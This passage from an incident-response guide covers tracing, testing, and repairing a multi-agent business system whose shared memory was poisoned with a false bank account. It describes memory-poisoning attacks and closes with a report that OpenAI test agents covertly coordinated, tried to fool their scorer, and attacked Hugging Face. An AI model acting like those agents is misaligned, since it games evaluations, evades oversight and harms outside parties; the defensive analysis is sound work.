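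| Question for the partner | Why the company needs the answer |
|---|---|
| Which runs received our request, directly or through your own agents' messages and memory? | To learn how far the search has to extend |
| Is any of it still in memory or waiting in a queue? | To stop new runs from reading it or acting on it |
| What external actions did those runs take? | To find payments, emails and changes that may need reversing |
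| Did any of them send something back to us? | To add it to the company's own list of tainted items |
| Did any of them pass it to another organisation? | To know whom to contact next |
| Which records did you search, for what period, and which are missing? | To distinguish "we found nothing" from "we have no log" |

The partner may refuse to share logs that contain its customers' data. It can still run the forward search itself and report only the external actions, anything it sent back, and the gaps in its records. The company can't fully check this report, but it can compare it with its own evidence, such as the reply its agent received. If the reply contains the false account number and the partner reports that no run used the request, one company's log is incomplete.

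Emails and payments also leave the organisation. For an email, the team may have to ask the recipient what they did after reading it and whether an agent reads that mailbox. For a payment, the bank can say where the money went and whether it is still there. If an outside party doesn't answer, the team should record that branch as unresolved.

### The supplier company's 39 runs

The supplier company's team starts with the 61 items and looks up their identifiers in the logs.

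| Step | Exposed runs found | Already counted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that received any of the 40 messages | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Runs that read any of the 20 memory entries or the summary | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Runs that the first 24 started by delegation | 15 | 0 | 39 |
| Runs that read anything else the 39 produced | None that are new | – | 39 |

At the first hop, 12 + 18 − 6 = 24 runs were exposed. Nine of those runs delegated tasks, which created another 15 exposed runs. Run 104 of the payment agent is one of the 15. It also read entry 412, but the search counts each run only once.

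The nightly summary was the only source of exposure for five of the 24 first-hop runs. If the team had left the summary off the starting list, they would have found only 19 of those runs (12 + 13 − 6) and missed any delegated runs that only the other five had started.

The 39 runs took seven external actions between them:

- three changes to suppliers' bank details in the company's database
- two payments, including the €4,200 from run 104
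- one email
- one task sent to a partner firm's agent

At least 32 of the 39 runs took no action, even if each action came from a different run. The team still needs to list the runs that took none, because their notes and plans may mislead agents later.

The three database changes are the most urgent, because any run that reads one of the altered records is exposed too. The database isn't part of the shared memory, so making the memory read-only didn't protect it. The team blocks agents from using the three records, then repeats the search to catch any run that read one in the meantime. The second search finds no additional exposed runs.

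The team can also check the list against a source that doesn't depend on the agents' logs, by asking the payment provider for every payment to the false account since Monday at 09:00. If the provider reports a payment that none of the 39 runs made, the search has missed a path, and the team can work backwards from that payment to find it.

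## Testing whether the outputs caused a downstream action

The supplier company's team has a list of 39 exposed runs and seven external actions, but some of those runs might have acted the same way even without the tainted data. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the records agent may have had a good reason to alter a supplier's details.

The team still has to find out which runs the data influenced. It can't check everything at once, so it should start with the actions that the false information probably caused. An insurer will want to know whether a payment resulted from the compromise or from an unrelated mistake. The remedy also depends on the cause. If the team blames the payment agent's model and replaces it, the new model will read the same false entry and may make the same payment.

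Because a model can respond differently to the same input, influence is a matter of probability:

effect = P(action | input with the tainted data) − P(action | input without it)

An effect of 0 means the tainted data made no difference to the action, and an effect of 1 means the action depended on it entirely. The log contains one outcome with the tainted data, but no outcome without it to compare it with.

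### Reading the transcript

The quickest method is to have a person or a model read the run's log and judge what went wrong. The reader can see the agent's input when it acted, the order of events, and any reason the agent gave.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone reading a log can't tell a cause from something that was merely present. They cite an analysis of 150 logs that lists poor checking among the ways agents fail, but also reports that it is frequent in successful runs. In their own study of a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks reached the agent through a service's response. That figure may reflect only how the collection was built, rather than any special danger in such responses, because 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way. Similarly,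 if most of the records agent's runs read a tainted entry, most of its mistakes will come after reading that entry, whatever caused them.

### How well automated methods find the error

Reading long logs is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts marked the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

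Of the three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, having a model read the whole log at once was best at identifying the responsible agent, and it was right in 53.5% of cases. Having a model read one step at a time was best at finding the right step, but it succeeded in only 14.2% of cases. Both figures are averages over four sets of results, which is why *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) does not rely on the headline accuracy. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

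Scores have since risen. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model maps which earlier content each step used, then follows suspicious steps forwards and backwards through the map. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a small specialised model on labelled failures. The table gives the percentage of failures for which each method found the right agent and the right step.

| Benchmark | Method | Agent | Step |
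|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best methods of 2025, using GPT-4o | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, reading the whole log | 62.5 | 17.9 |
| Who&When | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| Who&When Pro, text subset | GLM-5.2 reading the whole log | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Who&When Pro, text subset | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 85.4 | 80.3 |
| TracerTraj | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 54.3 | 32.7 |
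| TracerTraj | ASCon | 81.0 | 63.3 |

The choice of benchmark affects measured accuracy as much as the method does. GLM-5.2, reading the whole log, found the responsible step in 17.9% of the Who&When failures and 69.7% of those in Who&When Pro. Each failure in Who&When Pro comes from a single error inserted into a replayed run, and an inserted error is probably easier to spot than one that arose naturally. Some failures may not have a single responsible step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises the assumption that they all do, and instead collects separate judgements from several experts.

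These tools can help the team decide which logs to read first, but they look for the agent that made a mistake. In the supplier example, the payment agent may not have made one, since it paid the account it was given.

### Sixty-four failures that looked like the model's fault

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, studied how such tools perform on an attack through shared memory. Three agents wrote reports for a company using the same store of documents. The attacker uploaded a document that looked like ordinary company policy. The agents retrieved it as guidance, followed it, and included prohibited customer or patient identifiers in their reports. A classifier trained to detect memory poisoning never flagged the document.

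The researchers applied the three methods from Who&When to 64 failures that they knew the planted documents had caused. The binary-search method, which repeatedly picks the half of the log containing the error, attributed all 64 to the model. The method that reads everything at once attributed 32 to memory and 32 to the model, and the step-by-step method classified all 64 as ambiguous. The paper's abstract says that the attribution system attributed every failure to the model, but only the binary-search method did. Zhang and colleagues designed these methods to identify an agent and a step, so choosing between model and memory is a different task.

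Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that nobody can tell this attack from a badly behaved model by auditing the model. The proof assumes that the planted document looks the same as harmless text to the auditor. A team that has recorded who uploaded each document, and when, can pick out the documents from outside and test them, so the result applies mainly to teams that examine only the model. Such a team may retrain the model and see the violations stop, then return at the next reporting cycle because the planted document is still in the store.

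In the same experiments, the main model's written reasoning cited the planted document as the authority for its actions in 59 of 65 cases. In the other six, it complied without mentioning the document, so an investigator relying on stated reasons would have missed about one case in eleven. Asking the agent afterwards is even less reliable, because it generates a new answer from whatever record it is given and has no other access to the decision. That answer can be just a plausible story. An agent's account can help an investigator choose which entry to test, but the evidence has to come from the test.

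### Matching values and following paraphrases

A match on a rare value, such as an account number that appears in only one item of the run's input, is better evidence than the agent's stated reason. The match is much weaker evidence if two items contain the number. Even a unique match doesn't establish that the agent would have acted differently without the item, because the agent might have looked the number up elsewhere.

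Exact matching misses information that agents have reworded. When Ahad and colleagues searched the agents' outputs for patterns matching the prohibited identifiers, they found them in 19.5% of outputs. A second model, used to check the outputs by meaning, flagged 87.7%. The model may have flagged some harmless outputs, but a team using only the pattern search would have missed most of the outputs it flagged.

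Taint tracking tries to follow information through paraphrase by having a model decide whether a later text uses an earlier one. Deng and colleagues build a map in which each such link comes with an explanation of what the earlier step supplied and how the later one used it. This method can connect "pay the supplier's new account" to the entry that announced the account. But similar texts don't prove influence, since two agents may independently notice that supplier B is slow and both write it down. The method can also miss an earlier text's influence on a choice if that influence leaves no trace in the final text. Wang and colleagues, who include a system called NeuroTaint in their survey, advise more caution about research on auditing information flow than about better-established areas, because much of it has not been peer reviewed.

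A high search ranking doesn't show that an agent's output caused a later action. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that search in several steps, measured a document's causal effect on the rest of a run by deleting that one document from the results and replaying the run from that point. It reports that a document's usefulness measured at retrieval didn't predict this effect.

### Replaying one bank-detail change

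Replay reruns a recorded step with the tainted input removed or replaced. Of these methods, only replay produces outcomes without the tainted data.

Suppose run 118 of the records agent changed supplier 17's bank details to the false account. Its input contained one tainted item, a memory entry from the research agent that gave the false account as the supplier's new one. It also contained an invoice emailed by the attacker with the same account number. The team can't tell from matching alone which of the two led to the change, or whether the invoice would have been enough by itself, so it has to test this.

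1. It writes down what counts as a recurrence, here an attempt to save the false number in supplier 17's record.
2. It copies the run's recorded input to an isolated machine, with the same model version, system prompt and settings.
3. It disconnects the real tools and puts stand-ins in their place, which record each call and return the answer from the original log.
4. It runs the step ten times with the input unchanged and ten times with the entry replaced by a neutral one, alternating between the two.

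The neutral entry should have about the same length, position and source label as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models corrected the same false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was labelled as coming from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own earlier thought. If the label changed along with the content, investigators couldn't tell which change caused the result.

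The change recurs in all 10 reruns with the entry and in 1 of 10 without it. In the other nine reruns without the entry, the agent detects that the invoice doesn't match the supplier's record and holds the change for a person to review.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the entry made no difference. Eleven of the 20 reruns made the change. If the entry were irrelevant, any 10 of the 20 would be equally likely to be the ones that had it, and there are C(20,10) = 184,756 ways to choose them. In C(11,10) × C(9,0) = 11 of these, all ten reruns with the entry make the change. Another 11 are equally uneven in the opposite direction, so

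p = 22 / 184,756 ≈ 0.00012

Chance would produce such a split about once in 8,400 tests. Three reruns of each kind would have settled very little.

| Recurs with the entry | Recurs without it | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.00012 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.40 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.029 |

Even if the action recurs in all three reruns with the entry and in none of the three without it, the result falls short of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Small tests can also wrongly clear an entry. Suppose an entry doubles the chance of an action from 40% to 80%. With three reruns of each kind, the action would still recur at least as often without the entry as with it about 25% of the time. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), which measures the effect of individual steps by replay, therefore reports a measured effect of zero as "indistinguishable"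 at the number of samples taken, never as proof of no effect.

The estimated size of the effect, which the p-value doesn't measure, is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, but ten reruns leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of the change is 69% to 100% with the entry and 0.3% to 45% without it. If the entry never makes the change less likely, the estimated chance that this change depended on it is (1.0 − 0.1) / 1.0, or 90%. This estimate is strong enough to act on, but an insurer should also see the intervals.

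### A removal test on shared memory

Ahad and colleagues used the same idea to search a whole store for the entry responsible for a violation. They removed one entry at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and reran the agents three times after each removal. If the violation disappeared in at least two of the three reruns, they named the removed entry as the cause.

The test covered 25 attacks and 14 harmless scenarios. One attack was uninformative because the violation didn't recur reliably even with the planted entry in place. The test found the planted entry in 21 of the other 24 attacks and raised no false alarms in the harmless scenarios. A tool that judged entries by their content found none of the planted ones.

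The result is promising but less firm than it looks. A method that wrongly flagged an entry in one of every ten harmless scenarios would still have about a 23% chance of raising no false alarms in 14 of them. The published figures also come from the sixth run, the first to meet all the researchers' criteria. Two of the earlier runs produced a false alarm. Between runs, the researchers changed the number of trials for some models and replaced a borderline entry.

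All three misses had the same cause. One model kept producing patient identifiers after the planted entry was removed, because it picked them up from clinical text that had accumulated in the store. Removing one item at a time fails whenever another item is enough to produce the same action. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a system for this kind of testing. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) says the system detects such overlaps by measuring each event's effect in combination with others. More simply, a responder can start by removing all the tainted items together. If that changes the action, removing them one at a time may show which one mattered.

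### What can spoil a replay

A provider may have updated or retired the model version that made the original decision. If the newer version refuses changes to bank details more often, it may refuse this one in both sets of reruns, and the team would wrongly conclude that the entry had no effect. The team can check for this with the ten unedited reruns. If they rarely reproduce the original action, the team can't use the replay to rule out the entry as a cause.

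An unchanged model can still give different outputs for the same input. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* cites work that traces much of this variation to server load, because a provider processes requests in batches and the batch can slightly alter the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept that exact replay may be unavailable for models hosted by a provider, so the realistic aim is to compare how often the action occurs in each of the two kinds of rerun. Alternating between them spreads any drift over both. The team should also turn off response caching, since ten copies of one cached answer count as one rerun.

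A replay can differ from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how faithfully saved states reproduce the original run, using a simulation with no language model in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored 24 saved states, five copies of each. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When they restored that too, the copies all matched the original run.

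A team would have missed the fault if it had only compared its reruns with each other, or if it had checked only the final result, which was the same in every case. More reruns don't help. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replay to train coding agents, warns that averaging can't generally remove a systematic error.

The records agent's reconstructed input might lack a system prompt that nobody logged, or the original version of a database row that has since changed. If the false information had already altered a database record that run 118 read, the team would have to restore the correct record as well as remove the memory entry. Otherwise, the altered record would remain in the input, and the team would underestimate the false information's influence.

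If the tools are live, rerunning a payment twenty times could send the money twenty more times. Stand-in tools prevent this, but they can return results only for calls in the original log. Without the tainted entry, the agent may look up something new, such as the supplier's phone number. The team can then give it a read-only copy of the database as it stood at the time, or stop the rerun and mark it as incomplete. Counting a stopped rerun as "no recurrence" would exaggerate the tainted entry's influence, because the agent might have made the same change after the lookup.

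A full rerun can diverge for unrelated reasons, so *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which uses replay to improve what agents keep in their input, tests a single decision. It keeps the earlier steps fixed and changes only what the model sees at that point. The €4,200 payment needs two such tests, one for whether message 17 led run 93 to write entry 412 and one for whether entry 412 led run 104 to pay the false account. If the team has to let a run continue beyond one decision, it also needs runs with the original step for comparison. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for testing diagnoses of agent failures, restores the state, changes one step and lets the agent continue five times, then does the same with the original step. The second set shows how often the outcome changes just because the agent ran again.

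### Cases that stay undecided

Some runs will have incomplete inputs, a retired model, or results such as 6 of 10 against 3 of 10. The team shouldn't record these as cleared. It can decide how to handle them by comparing the harm of a wrong clearance, *H*, with the cost of treating the run as influenced, *C*. If *p* is the probability that the tainted data influenced the run, the team should treat the run as influenced when

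*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose confirming an account number by phone costs €50 of staff time, and wrongly clearing a payment would lose €4,200. The team should make the call if the chance of influence is above about 1.2%, as it will be for almost any exposed payment. Now suppose a planner chose supplier A over B after reading a tainted report, and the wrong choice costs €2,000. Cancelling the order would cost €3,000, so the team should keep it even if the report certainly influenced the choice. A cheaper measure, such as having a person review the next order, may still be worthwhile.

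*p* is hard to estimate. Published rates are a poor guide because they vary so much with the agent's job. When the harm would be serious or irreversible, the team should use the highest value of *p* that the evidence allows. If a run only wrote notes, quarantining them is usually so little trouble that the team can treat the run as influenced without a replay.

The team can use this rule to decide what to do about a run, but it needs stronger evidence to assign blame. For example, it may treat a payment as influenced when deciding whether to phone the supplier, and still report the cause to the insurer as undecided. It should keep the run's input and a note of what was missing, because a partner's log or an archived copy of the model may make a proper test possible later.

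## Repairing memory and reversing actions

By Wednesday the supplier company's team knows which memory entries are tainted and which runs they probably influenced. The tainted entries are in quarantine, and the rest of the shared memory is still read-only. The team has to rebuild that memory before the agents can work normally again. It also has to deal with the seven external actions.

### Four ways to repair the memory

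| Repair | What the team does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the suspect entries | Removes the research agent's 20 entries and nothing else | Copies and summaries made by other agents remain |
| Full reset | Empties the shared memory | The agents lose everything they had stored |
| Rollback | Restores a copy saved before Monday 09:00, then redoes the later work without the suspect entries | The team redoes 30 hours of work, much of it unaffected |
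| Selective replay | Removes the suspect entries and everything derived from them, then redoes only the affected writes | It needs a complete record of each entry's sources |

Suppose that on Monday afternoon the planner wrote a note comparing delivery times, using four messages from the records agent and two from the research agent. Deleting the 20 entries would leave this note in place. Selective replay removes the note and reruns that write with only the four clean messages. Entry 412 came only from the false message 17, so the team removes it without rerunning anything. The team works through the writes in their original order because a later note may have used an earlier one.

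*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined. When an agent acts on a record that later turns out to be poisoned, most of the surveyed systems provide neither a definite list of decisions to repair nor a way to return to a known good state.

Systems that do support rollback may suit other kinds of failure better. *SafeHarness* (2026) saves the agent's files and memory every few steps and restores the latest copy when it confirms an attack. The supplier company noticed the attack after 30 hours, so the latest copy would contain the false account number. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's input and working environment together, and lets the agent keep information from the failed attempt. This information helps after an ordinary mistake, but it could be tainted after a compromise.

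Rollback can also create new errors. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) identifies five recurring ways a legitimate rollback can invalidate information that security depends on, even when nobody has tampered with the saved copy. Restoring an agent's memory doesn't reverse what has happened outside the agent. If the supplier company restores Monday morning's memory, it loses the notes about which invoices the payment agent has since paid, and the agent may pay them again. Jing and colleagues add that rollback is much harder once agents share memory.

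### Uyar's comparison of the repairs

Ali Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* compares these repairs directly. The undated paper is on a personal website, with no sign of peer review. Uyar built a small agent that searches and reads local files and stores information between sessions. Each stored item lists the items it came from. When an item is known to be malicious, the system removes everything stored that derives from it and redoes the affected writes if it can clean their inputs. Otherwise it rolls back to a saved state and redoes all the later work.

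Each test had four sessions. The agent read a malicious file in the first session and gathered harmless information in the second. Uyar then applied a repair. The third session tested whether the attack still worked, and the fourth tested whether the agent could use harmless facts it had stored. Uyar used eight chains of tasks, two kinds of memory and two kinds of attack, which gave 32 attacked histories. Each history went through six treatments, for 192 runs. The table covers the more explicit of the two attacks.

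| Treatment | Attack success afterwards | Harmless memory kept | Model calls, retrieval memory | Model calls, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Deleting the suspect entries | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Full reset | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Removing everything derived, redoing nothing | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback | 0 | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | 0 | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

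Only rollback and selective replay both ended the attack and kept harmless memory. The unrepaired agent also made eight calls, presumably for the last two sessions. If so, repairing the retrieval memory took one extra call with selective replay and nine with rollback. Removing everything derived from the attack without redoing any writes kept nothing useful, so the benefit came from redoing the writes. On rolling summaries, selective replay always fell back to rollback because the system classified redoing individual writes as unsafe.

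These results are weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests. The tests used a program with fixed rules instead of a language model, and each figure covers only eight histories. The stealthier attack often faded without any repair, so those histories are of little use for comparing methods. Deleting the suspect entries also worked better than it would in most real stores, where copies remain.

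Uyar then tested a live language model, Qwen2.5 14B, on two of the task chains, running each three times with no recovery and three times with selective replay. The attack succeeded in all six unrepaired runs and in none of the six repaired ones, where the agent also answered every later question correctly. In one chain, a malicious file contained an instruction to consult a restricted document about travel expenses. The repair removed four stored items and redid two writes, after which the agent used the public policy again and still remembered a harmless fact about expense limits. However, these runs covered only two tasks and didn't include rollback. Results were less stable in live tests with rolling summaries.

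Agents that clean up their own memory do less well. In *MemSecBench*, agents were asked in general terms to repair their memory, without being told which entry was malicious. They removed the harmful content in 86.3% of poisoned cases but preserved all the required harmless memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. The harness, the software surrounding the agent, made a large difference. With the A-MEM memory system, the success rate was 88% to 93% under the OpenClaw harness and 21% to 49% under Hermes. A company therefore has to test its own combination of memory system and harness.

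### Retro and Warp

Selective replay adapts a method for repairing ordinary computers. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) described Retro, which logs what programs read and write and takes regular snapshots of the files. An administrator identifies the attacker's first action. Retro restores the files that action changed, removes the action from the history, and reruns the legitimate programs it influenced. If their outputs change, Retro does the same for the programs that used those outputs.

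Retro doesn't rerun a program if the parts of its input that matter are unchanged. Suppose an attacker adds an account to a computer's password file, and Alice later logs in. Her login reads the same file but depends only on her own entry, so Retro doesn't have to repeat it. Retro repaired six of ten attack scenarios without help, needed the user to confirm something in two, and left some work to redo by hand in the other two. Its logging slowed the computer by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes a day, depending on the workload. It can't directly undo an intrusion whose logs have expired.

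*Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) presents Warp, a recovery system that doesn't require the administrator to find the attack. After a developer fixes a security flaw in a website's code, Warp reruns past requests through the fixed version. If a request produces the same result as before, it didn't exploit the flaw. If the result differs, Warp repairs whatever depended on it. When a user's past action no longer makes sense, such as editing a page the attacker created, Warp saves the conflict for that user and continues the repair.

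The supplier company could use a similar check to look for other poisoned pages. The team would filter hidden text out of the pages the research agent has read, regenerate the reports, and compare them with the originals. A language model's wording may vary between runs for no important reason, so the team should compare account numbers, prices and dates instead of whole reports.

### What selective replay assumes

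According to Uyar's proposition, the stored memory no longer depends on the suspect items after selective replay. This holds under four assumptions, which are easier to meet for a single agent reading local files than for the supplier company's five agents.

Uyar assumes that earlier sessions can affect later ones only through stored items that the system tracks, which excludes hidden model state and chat history held by other software. In the supplier example, the false account number also reached a database and a partner firm's agent. People can carry it between sessions too, for example when a buyer reads the planner's report on Monday and types the number into a new request on Thursday. The team can treat database records as part of the memory it repairs, but it has to warn the staff separately.

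Each item's list of sources also has to be complete. The nightly summary lists none, so a program that relied on source lists would leave it in place. The team can add the missing sources by hand. If the harness lists everything in a run's input as a source, much of the memory may count as derived from the attack, and selective replay would then save little over rollback.

The list of suspects can include harmless items, but it must include every real source of the attack. Uyar's system received this list from outside, and it usually contained a single malicious file. The supplier company's 60 outputs include everything the research agent produced, but not the attacker's invoice with the same account number. That invoice alone misled the records agent in one rerun of run 118, so the team must also block it to keep agents from reading it after the repair.

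Language models don't meet the final assumption, that redoing a write from the same inputs gives the same result. Still, a new note that uses only clean sources can't contain anything from the attack, whatever its wording. Similarly, when a program behaves unpredictably, Warp may produce any of several repaired states, but each is free of the attack's effects. The new note may still omit a useful fact that the old one contained, which may change later notes. To limit this, the team can keep the recorded output of every write whose inputs haven't changed.

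### Repair across services

*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, which extends this kind of repair to separate organisations. Each web service runs its own copy of Aire and repairs its own data. Every request and response has an identifier, so a service can later request that another correct a particular one. Aire defines four types of message for requesting repairs.

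| Message | Purpose | Possible use in the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| `replace` | Correct an earlier request | Send the partner's agent the same task without the false account number |
| `delete` | Cancel an earlier request and its effects | Withdraw the task entirely |
| `create` | Add a request that should have happened | Request a delivery quote that the planner would otherwise have ordered |
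| `replace_response` | Correct an earlier response | Receive a corrected report from the partner |

If another service is offline, or the login details needed to message it have expired, Aire queues the message and finishes the local repair without waiting. For a while, some services are repaired and others aren't. Chandra and colleagues accept this if each service looks as though an ordinary user had just changed its data, since many web services already have to handle such changes.

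In one test, a misconfigured login service let an attacker post malicious code on a discussion site, which copied the code to a third service. The administrator cancelled the faulty configuration, and Aire removed the attacker's post and the copied code. The discussion site had to redo only 105 of its 2,196 requests. When the third service was offline, Aire repaired the other two first and repaired the third once it came back online. When the third service stayed offline, Aire notified the discussion site's administrator.

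Repair messages are a security risk because an attacker could use them to rewrite another organisation's records. Aire leaves each service to decide who may request a repair. In the supplier company's case, a message asking the partner to use a different account number looks just like the original fraud, so staff should confirm the correction by calling a number they already had. Aire works automatically only between services that run it, so the two companies may have to make all these requests by hand.

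### Actions that replay can't undo

Selective replay can remove the instruction that led to a payment, but the money has still gone. For each external action, the team can choose from four responses:

- **Reverse** it by restoring the earlier state, as with a database record.
- **Compensate** for it with a new action that offsets the harm.
- **Correct** the information that somebody received.
- **Notify** anyone who may need to take action themselves.

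Course notes from the University of Washington contrast compensation with selective replay. Their examples of compensation are cancelled orders after the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in American share prices, and free credit monitoring after a data breach. Similarly, when repair changes what a user should have seen on screen, Retro emails the user the difference. When a past network message would have been different, Retro prompts the administrator to ignore it, send it again, or resolve it by hand.

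The supplier company's team checks its seven actions and decides what to do about each.

| Action | What the team finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier 17's bank details changed | A tainted entry probably led run 118 to save the false account | Reverse the change after confirming the correct number |
| Supplier 71's bank details changed | The records agent confused this sole trader with supplier 17 and saved the false account | Reverse the change and notify the supplier |
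| Supplier 22's bank details changed | The supplier really had changed banks | Keep the new details |
| Payment of €4,200 | Supplier 17's money went to the false account | Ask the bank to recover it, and pay supplier 17 |
| Payment of €1,860 | The correct amount went to another supplier's correct account | Leave it alone |
| Email to supplier 17 | The mail agent announced that the company had paid the invoice | Send a correction |
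| Task for the partner's agent | The task included the false account number | Ask the partner to cancel it and trace its effects |

The team starts with the €4,200, because the attacker may move it at any moment. The bank can ask for the money back but may not get it. Supplier 17 still has to be paid, so the company could lose the full €4,200. A person should make the second payment under a unique reference that the payment provider will accept only once, in case a restarted agent also tries to pay the invoice.

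Before reversing a database change, the team checks whether anyone has since made a legitimate change to the same record. If several runs share one database connection, it may be hard to tell which run made the change. *Ancora* (2025) deals with this problem in web applications by matching each database operation to a request's network connection and the period when the request was active. A company could apply the same idea to its agents' tool calls if it kept records of their connections and timing.

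If an agent discloses confidential information, the company can't make the recipient forget it, but it can work out what the recipient saw and notify those affected. Chandra and colleagues suggest extending Aire to compare the confidential data a service first released with what it released during repair. Any data released only the first time is a possible leak.

### Whom to tell outside the company

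The company should contact its bank first, then suppliers 17 and 71 and the partner firm. It should give each of them the false account number, the dates involved and a known contact for questions. It should also report the fraud to the police and check how soon its insurance policy requires notice.

Some incidents have legal deadlines as well. The following duties were in force at the start of 2026.

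| Rule | Who must report, and when it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, EU | Organisations responsible for personal data, unless a breach is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible; affected people without undue delay if their risk is high |
| NIS2 Directive, EU, applied through national laws | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, for significant incidents | An early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification |
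| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), EU | Banks and other financial firms, for major technology incidents | A first report within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, US | Most US public companies, for material cybersecurity incidents | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |

The GDPR is most relevant to the supplier company. Supplier 71 is a sole trader, so its bank details are personal data, and an unauthorised change to them can count as a breach even if nobody stole anything. If the team becomes aware of that breach at 11:00 on Wednesday, the 72-hour reporting deadline is 11:00 on Saturday. The company can send a partial report and add details later. If it decides the risk is too low to report, it must still document the breach.

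A single misdirected payment of €4,200 is unlikely to count as a significant incident under NIS2. The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but an agent that pays invoices would not normally be classed as high-risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to report to high-risk breaches, so the company's lawyers should check which version applies when an incident occurs.

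### Returning paused agents to service

The team closes every paused run that has read tainted text and gives any unfinished legitimate tasks to new runs. The repaired system should pass four tests before those new runs receive real permissions.

1. The team repeats its earlier searches on every live store and finds no tainted text.
2. The agents can still find the harmless information they need, such as correct prices and delivery times. Without this test, an empty memory would pass.
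3. With stand-in tools, the agents handle copies of the affected tasks correctly. The team includes run 104's payment and run 118's change of bank details, and repeats each several times.
4. The repaired agents behave much like new agents that never had access to the tainted data.

The comparison in the fourth test can reveal traces that a search misses. Lin and colleagues describe After-DeleteBench, which compares agents that saw information before its deletion with agents that never saw it. The benchmark checks whether an agent can reconstruct the deleted information, write it back into memory or recall it in a later session.

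The company then restores permissions gradually. The records and mail agents can resume routine work first, while a person continues to approve changes to bank details. The planner follows, and the payment agent comes last. The company should replace the research agent instead of restarting it, and block the poisoned page. It also needs a permanent rule that nobody can pay a new account before a person confirms the account number through a known contact, because another page could otherwise cause the same incident.

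A short run of good behaviour isn't enough to drop these controls. *SafeHarness* can start restoring permissions after five steps without a violation. If each step were an independent test, an agent that failed 45% of the time would still pass five in a row about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 tests without a failure. It can run most of these tests with stand-in tools, but the tests need to vary, because repeating one easy invoice 300 times would show little about other payments.

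*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a repair covers only the derived data that investigators have found. It recommends recording what the team repaired and tested, what it couldn't reach, and what remains uncertain. People affected by the repair should also be able to challenge it and have the case reopened. The supplier company can therefore restart its own agents before the partner answers, as long as it keeps the partner's replies in quarantine. If the partner later finds another run that used the false account number, the team adds that run's outputs to the suspect list and repeats the trace and repair from there.

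## How investigators reconstructed the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The supplier company had to trace 60 outputs through 39 runs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, too many for any team to read.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit known software flaws. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment. Many had tasks that were impossible as written. While looking for a way round this problem, some noticed that the service all the agents used to install software could also carry messages. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents used it as a message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), those agents mainly hoped to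 learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

The agents in this incident count as compromised because of their own misconduct; unlike in the supplier example, no outsider compromised the first one. Each agent that read the board and joined in became a new source of suspect outputs, so a forward search could not start from a short list of agents.

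The compromise window had no obvious beginning. The main board dates from 8 July, but OpenAI later found a message from one agent to others on 12 May and a stray file from 20 April. The period OpenAI set for METR began on 26 June, when OpenAI says a model first gained administrator access to the service. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, when nearly all the activity METR read took place.

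### How each visit widened the data

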